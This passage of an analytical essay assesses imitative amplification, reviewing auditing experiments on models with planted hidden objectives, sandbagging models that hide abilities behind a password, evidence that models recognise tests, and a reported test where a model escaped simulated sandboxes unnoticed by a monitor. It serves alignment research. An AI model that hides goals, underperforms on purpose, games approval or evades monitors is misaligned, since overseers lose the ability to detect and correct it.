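Checking for myopia is an example of what Hubinger calls *precursor checking*, or looking for something that deception requires. It fails if a model can become deceptive some other way. For instance, a model that plans only a short distance ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself, and so act much like one that plans far ahead.

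Relaxed adversarial training, which trains the model on the overseer's verdict, would need rung 6, or rung 8 if the model were already deceptive. The tools can be weaker under intermittent oversight, because discarding models that fail puts much less pressure on a tool than adjusting every parameter at every step to satisfy it. The proposal may still need some robust tools. Hubinger guesses that the most achievable route to rung 4 is through rung 3, with developers training models to be transparent everywhere so that the overseer can then inspect them.

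One critic doubted that the rungs are connected in this way. The critic called the two kinds of transparency "partial" and "comprehensive", and expected comprehensive understanding to need a fundamentally different approach, so progress on partial understanding mostly wouldn't help with the hard part. Researchers would first have to find chunks of the network that affect the rest only through a narrow channel, and so rule out every other interaction. They would then have to connect what those chunks represent to things in the real world.

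A reader of *Transparency Trichotomy* took this further and argued that nobody knows what kind of understanding would rule out bad behaviour. Researchers can recognise simple filters in an image network, but they probably couldn't tell if those filters together formed a search algorithm. If these critics are right, the number of components researchers can explain would be a poor measure of how close the tools are to rung 4. A better measure is whether people or models using the tools can find a fault that someone else has hidden.

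### Searching for planted faults

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. This was a success for auditing, but it covered only one model and one objective, and people who already know the answer cannot repeat the exercise. Other researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents.

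Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and combined each way with two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

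With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, and it didn't look inside the target. On the easiest group of models, tools that read or changed the target's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. In the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

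Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal the right evidence without helping the investigator. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, sometimes helped a lot, raising the investigator's score from 1 success in 16 to 8 on a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation. On the model that faked programming solutions, they revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models produced false confessions.

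This is the closest existing test of a model helping to inspect another model. In Hubinger's proposal, a human would also take part, and might have made better use of the programming clue. The human would also have the advantage of comparing the new model with its predecessor. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training, and inferred the subject of that training much better than agents that could only ask questions.

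In other respects the benchmark made the task easier, because the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Even if the investigator really had a 58% chance of catching a deceptive model, a clean result would only lower the estimated probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 4.5%. The benchmark also can't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model, because every model in it had a fault.

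*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a harder game that did include harmless models. It studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which was which, using the models' answers and *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

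The probes worked better than reading the models' answers. They correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team couldn't tell which results to trust. The team then had another 80 person-hours in a second phase, when it could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored every sandbagging model to its full ability. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The method is useful when developers know which ability a model may be hiding and can demonstrate it. They couldn't write an example for a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, because nobody knows those factors.

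### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer and can count what an auditor missed. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. It may be easier because training on a narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, whereas a fault that developed over the whole of training might be spread throughout it. It may be harder because the model doesn't have to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues, for example, trained their models directly to underperform. A model that worked out its own plan to deceive might reveal it in its reasoning, or might adapt to the auditors' methods.

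The failures are more informative than the successes because worst-case transparency requires tools that would find any fault. Missing one kind of fault counts against it, even if the tools find 14 other kinds. The failures should be discounted somewhat, because rung 4 only requires tools to work on models that ordinary training would produce, and a team trying to fool auditors may create a model that ordinary training never would. Still, the tools often failed on models with fairly simple faults and no plan of their own to evade inspection, which makes it hard to believe that they would reliably find deceptive alignment.

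### Inspection and monitoring in practice

Developers already use some of these methods on leading models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, says simple probes are starting to enter production use. More advanced tools for reading internals remain experimental aids to auditing, and the report calls them a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere. One such loss occurs when models recognise a test and behave differently during it. The report says this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits, and cites as an example the safety testing described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

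Current models often work through a problem in text before answering, and overseers can read that text without special tools. But in December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make this oversight possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

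*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. The article also describes a test in which AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

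These results matter for imitative amplification because distillation removes written reasoning by design. When H consults M(3), anyone can read the sub-questions and the replies. M(4) then learns to produce the final answer in a single pass, so any intermediate steps that remain are inside the network. GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that models can do a good deal of work in a single pass. The overseer would therefore have to rely more on transparency tools than someone monitoring a model that reasons in writing.

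Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what developers currently rely on to argue that their models are safe. It argues that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

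METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a fairly brief review of this argument in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's check of the text. A review on these terms can test Anthropic's reasoning, but it can't independently establish whether the company's methods would have found a hidden fault, which Hubinger's overseer has to know before passing a model.

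## What imitation and inspection cost in capability

A model that passes every inspection is of little use if a rival's uninspected model is much better or arrives much sooner. Imitation can hold a model back because it learns only to copy a human with a helper. Inspection raises the cost of development because developers have to discard models that fail after paying to train them.

### How far copying people can go

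In 2020 Hubinger thought that imitating human language (text with embedded images and videos) would probably be efficient enough to train a model for highly cognitive work, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Imitative amplification is a language-modelling problem, so general progress on language models should carry over to it. He also thought that the most important job for the first advanced AI might be to help design the second, a task that requires reasoning but no motor skill.

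A common criticism of imitation is that it treats all examples alike, so copying a greeting counts as much as copying the key step of a proof. Hubinger answered that developers can select the examples the model most needs or give important ones more weight in the loss. This weighting doesn't change the goal of training, because a model that matches its target on every question still has the lowest possible loss.

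How good the target can become depends on HCH, the unlimited tree of people that training moves it toward. Hubinger's condition is that people can always break a problem they can't solve into easier ones. If some problems can be solved only by a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, the scheme will fail on them. The condition only has to hold for the people whose answers the developers collect, and the developers can select and train those people.

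Splitting a task among copies of a model doesn't have to be efficient. As Christiano and colleagues pointed out, if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to learn from. The copies can work one after another, and nobody has to manage rivalries among them. The trained model doesn't have to follow the human's steps, and may learn to handle the problem as a whole.

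### Experiments on splitting problems

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy tasks in 2018, with a short program in place of the human. In one task, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after a number of shuffles, such as 40. The program splits 40 shuffles into two lots of 20, then 20 into two lots of 10, and so on down to a single shuffle, which it can look up. The model learns to give the answer for 40 directly.

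The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification consulted the program that split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because a second model learned to imitate it. This suggests that teaching a model how to split problems can take far fewer examples than teaching it the answers, although Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of splitting.

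The loop used about twice as much computation per question as training alone. Each amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each of the two models, and the model then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. The ratio could be much higher on harder questions. If an answer took 100 calls and the model trained on it only once, amplification would multiply the computation by about a hundred, assuming that a call uses as much computation as a training step.

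The program could always split the question, so these experiments don't test whether people can split interesting problems. Ought (2018) tested this in seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and each person usually had 90 seconds to work on one small piece. Questions that take one person 5–10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, and the participants finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and described the task as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

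Ought also ran a relay in which each person worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. Participants made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, taking about 47 hours, and solved four. This poor result doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the work, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone and some introduced bugs that later participants inherited.

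A later experiment (Ought, 2020) asked people to judge arguments instead of producing answers. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it, supported by smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument. With settings chosen afterwards to keep errors low, their combined verdicts accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. With two other settings Ought reported, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, not much better than guessing.

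Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One claim said that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but hard to show in a 200-character quotation. In these small experiments, Ought also couldn't tell whether arguments with two layers worked better than arguments with one. This was the most important question for imitative amplification, which depends on each added layer making the answers better.

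Language models can now do some of the splitting themselves. EleutherAI, an open research group, tried this with GPT-3 on arithmetic tasks that the model couldn't otherwise do. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) covers amplification while a model is answering. Imitative amplification also requires the model to learn to give the amplified answer directly, and then to improve again when a human consults it.

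### When the target outgrows the model

The tree of people the model has to imitate grows with every round. Eventually a model of fixed size will be unable to reproduce the tree's work, and Christiano thinks imitation then goes badly wrong.

His essay *Against mimicry* explains why with the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over just as the person does. People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does that, so slow stacking never counts as a match. Knocking the pile over matches the person 5% of the time, so by many natural measures the best imitation is a robot that always fails.

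Something similar could happen with text. Suppose Amp(M) writes a long, correct proof that M can't follow. M might imitate it most closely by writing something with the same length and vocabulary but no valid argument. An honest partial proof would be more useful, but might look less like Amp(M)'s proof.

One reader suggested a measure of distance that treats slow stacking as close to fast stacking. This would work for blocks, but nobody has an equally good measure for answers to open questions. In the discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, one contributor replied that a good predictor would still learn whatever human behaviour it could, and that wanting it to solve the task anyway is just wishing for safe advanced AI. That is a fair defence of imitating ordinary people, but it is weaker for amplification, which keeps making the target harder until the model can't keep up.

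Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, suggested that the overseer could work below its full ability, as a teacher does with a child. The overseer would gradually make its answers harder. If the model stopped learning, the overseer would go back and try to teach the same thing another way.

Christiano had described a similar idea in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur both attempt a task, and another AI, Eva, guesses who produced which result. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass as the other, but Hugh must always complete the task. Hugh would learn to stack the blocks slowly, and Arthur could then copy him.

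Arthur learns only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns no way to move. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him and Arthur apart, and he may need transparency tools for that. Wei Dai's remedy would probably prevent useless copies, but it can't make a model learn more than its capacity allows. GPT-6 Astra's ability to do mathematics without written steps suggests that this limit rises as models improve.

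### Training on approval

Christiano's usual proposal is to have the model maximise a score. In approval-based amplification, this score is Amp(M)'s rating of the model's answer. The robot would then stack the blocks slowly, because a judge would prefer that to a collapsed pile. People often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, so approval may also provide a richer training signal. A model could even get approval for an idea no human would have had.

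Hubinger worries that a model could also win approval for a bad idea that sounds convincing. Developers would notice if such ideas failed quickly when people tried them, but if the ideas took years to fail, approval would wrongly look more competitive than imitation in the meantime. One proposed defence is for the human to write an answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it. Hubinger doubts this would work, because the human still reads the model's answer and may change their mind about what counts as close.

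Christiano has another argument for accepting the risk. To be competitive, a finished system will need to search many possible actions for the one that scores best. That search will find any weakness in the scoring, so developers have to fix those weaknesses even if they don't use approval in training. One reply was that a search run by the overseer is safer than one run by the training process, because the overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how many options to consider.

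William Saunders, who worked with Ought on its experiments, takes a position between the two. Posting as William_S in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), he considered training a model to search for the answer that the amplified overseer would rate highest. He would use this approval-based training only for problems that people can't split without such a search, and imitation for the rest. He is concerned that many problems may need the search. For instance, he wasn't sure how imitation alone could discover better ways of splitting problems than people already use.

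This position seems the most sensible of the three, because the blocks example shows a real fault in imitation but doesn't make approval safer. It leaves open how much of the work people want from advanced AI is suited to imitation.

### Frontier models combine imitation with reinforcement learning

Developers of frontier models have mostly not relied on imitation alone. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they steered their models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards behaviour that people rate highly. In 2026 they still train a model to predict text first, then improve it with reinforcement learning.

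In mathematics or programming, an automatic check can often supply the reward, so the model can improve without anyone showing it a better answer. One reader of Hubinger's proposals compared human feedback on each move of a chess game with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of playing against itself. Another replied that a real but expensive solution would still be better than none. The chess comparison is a stronger objection for tasks with a clear score than for questions of policy or judgement, where reinforcement learning also needs somebody to say what a good answer is.

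Current practice makes the standard harder to meet, but it doesn't show that imitative amplification would fail, since text prediction copies people who had no model to consult. Each round improves the model only if a human consulting M gives better answers than M alone, and this has to hold on every task that matters. If M is already better than the human at a task, the human may add mistakes, and training would then make M worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. With an extra term in the loss that favoured confident answers, it reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was well above its supervisor but below its own usual ability.

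Developers could train a model by imitation first and by reinforcement learning afterwards, but they would lose the safety argument for pure imitation. A critic of such arguments gave the example of a Pac-Man program that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts, and could lose that kindness if it is trained further for a high score. Hubinger has suggested a less drastic compromise, in which developers infer a reward from what the amplified human does and train a model to maximise it. This might make the model more capable, because it would learn what the human wants without being limited to the human's methods, but it could also do things the human never would.

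### The price of a failed inspection

Suppose that a round of training costs T, each inspection costs c, and a newly trained model passes with probability p, independently of earlier attempts. Developers will train 1/p models on average before one passes, so the expected cost of a completed round is

$$\frac{T+c}{p}.$$

With T = 100 and c = 10, the costs are:

| Chance of passing | Models trained, on average | Expected cost |
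|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,100 |

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of resources and inspecting it takes 10. If one model in ten passes inspection, producing one that passes takes 1,100 units on average, compared with 100 for a rival that doesn't inspect. Halving the resources needed for inspection reduces the total only to 1,050, whereas doubling the chance of passing reduces it to 550. Hubinger has said that a constant-factor overhead would probably be acceptable even in a race, but the factor here could be 2 or 11, and few leading developers would stay ahead at 11.

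Saved checkpoints only modestly reduce the work of correcting a fault. In the earlier example with 16 checkpoints, the developers found the fault with four extra inspections and went back to checkpoint 10. The search took 40 units, repeating the last six steps took 37.5, and inspecting the new model took 10, for a total of 87.5. Starting the round again would have taken 110.

A team that is short of time but not money could train several models at once. At p = 0.1, it would need 22 models for a 90% chance that at least one passes, at a total cost of 2,420. The formula is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the attempts are independent, and models trained in the same way are likely to share faults. For example, if the method reliably produces models that nobody can interpret, all 22 will fail.

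Hubinger recognised in 2020 that models might rarely pass the check if imitation doesn't naturally produce transparent ones. The overseer rejects anything it can't understand, so p depends on the tools as well as on how many models are dangerous. Auditors in the AISI exercise wrongly accused all three harmless models, which suggests that p could be low. It may also fall from round to round, because each model has to compress more work into a single pass and may become harder to read. If p were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three successive rounds, the total would be about 1,442, compared with 300 without inspections, and three-quarters of it would come from the last round.

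In an online discussion in 2019, Hubinger considered keeping oversight out of the loss entirely and having developers fix or retrain models until one was acceptable. He expected such approaches "to not be very competitive". In 2020 he described a very similar arrangement but was less definite, saying that it could fail if the check was too hard to pass. He didn't explain the change in emphasis, and the 2020 analysis doesn't answer his earlier doubt.

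His 2020 comparison with relaxed adversarial training, which adds the overseer's verdict to the loss, partly supports the doubt. That method needs much more of the overseer's time, but it trains the model to pass inspection. If it raised p from 0.5 to 0.9, developers could spend up to 98 on oversight per attempt, instead of 10, before it became the more expensive option. Hubinger has also suggested training an approximation of the overseer that needs fewer resources, for use between full inspections. The saving is real only if the models have become easier to understand, and not just better at satisfying the overseer. Approval-based amplification could lower p, because a model that was gaming the human's approval would benefit from hiding it.

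### Whether the two kinds of competitiveness are really one

A reader of Hubinger's proposals questioned the distinction between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. If more training always improves a model, the reader argued, then a model that isn't good enough just needs more training, and all that matters is how quickly performance rises with spending. Someone replied that most training methods eventually level off, as AlphaZero's playing strength did, and then need a new idea. The reader answered that a single model levels off, but a series of larger models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, does not. Another reader added that training is a one-time expense, while poor performance affects developers every time they use the system.

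More money can solve only some of imitative amplification's problems. A larger budget can pay for more failed inspections, more rounds and a larger model that can copy a more difficult target. But it can't take the model beyond HCH, the tree of people it imitates, because even a perfect imitation can't solve a problem that the tree can't.
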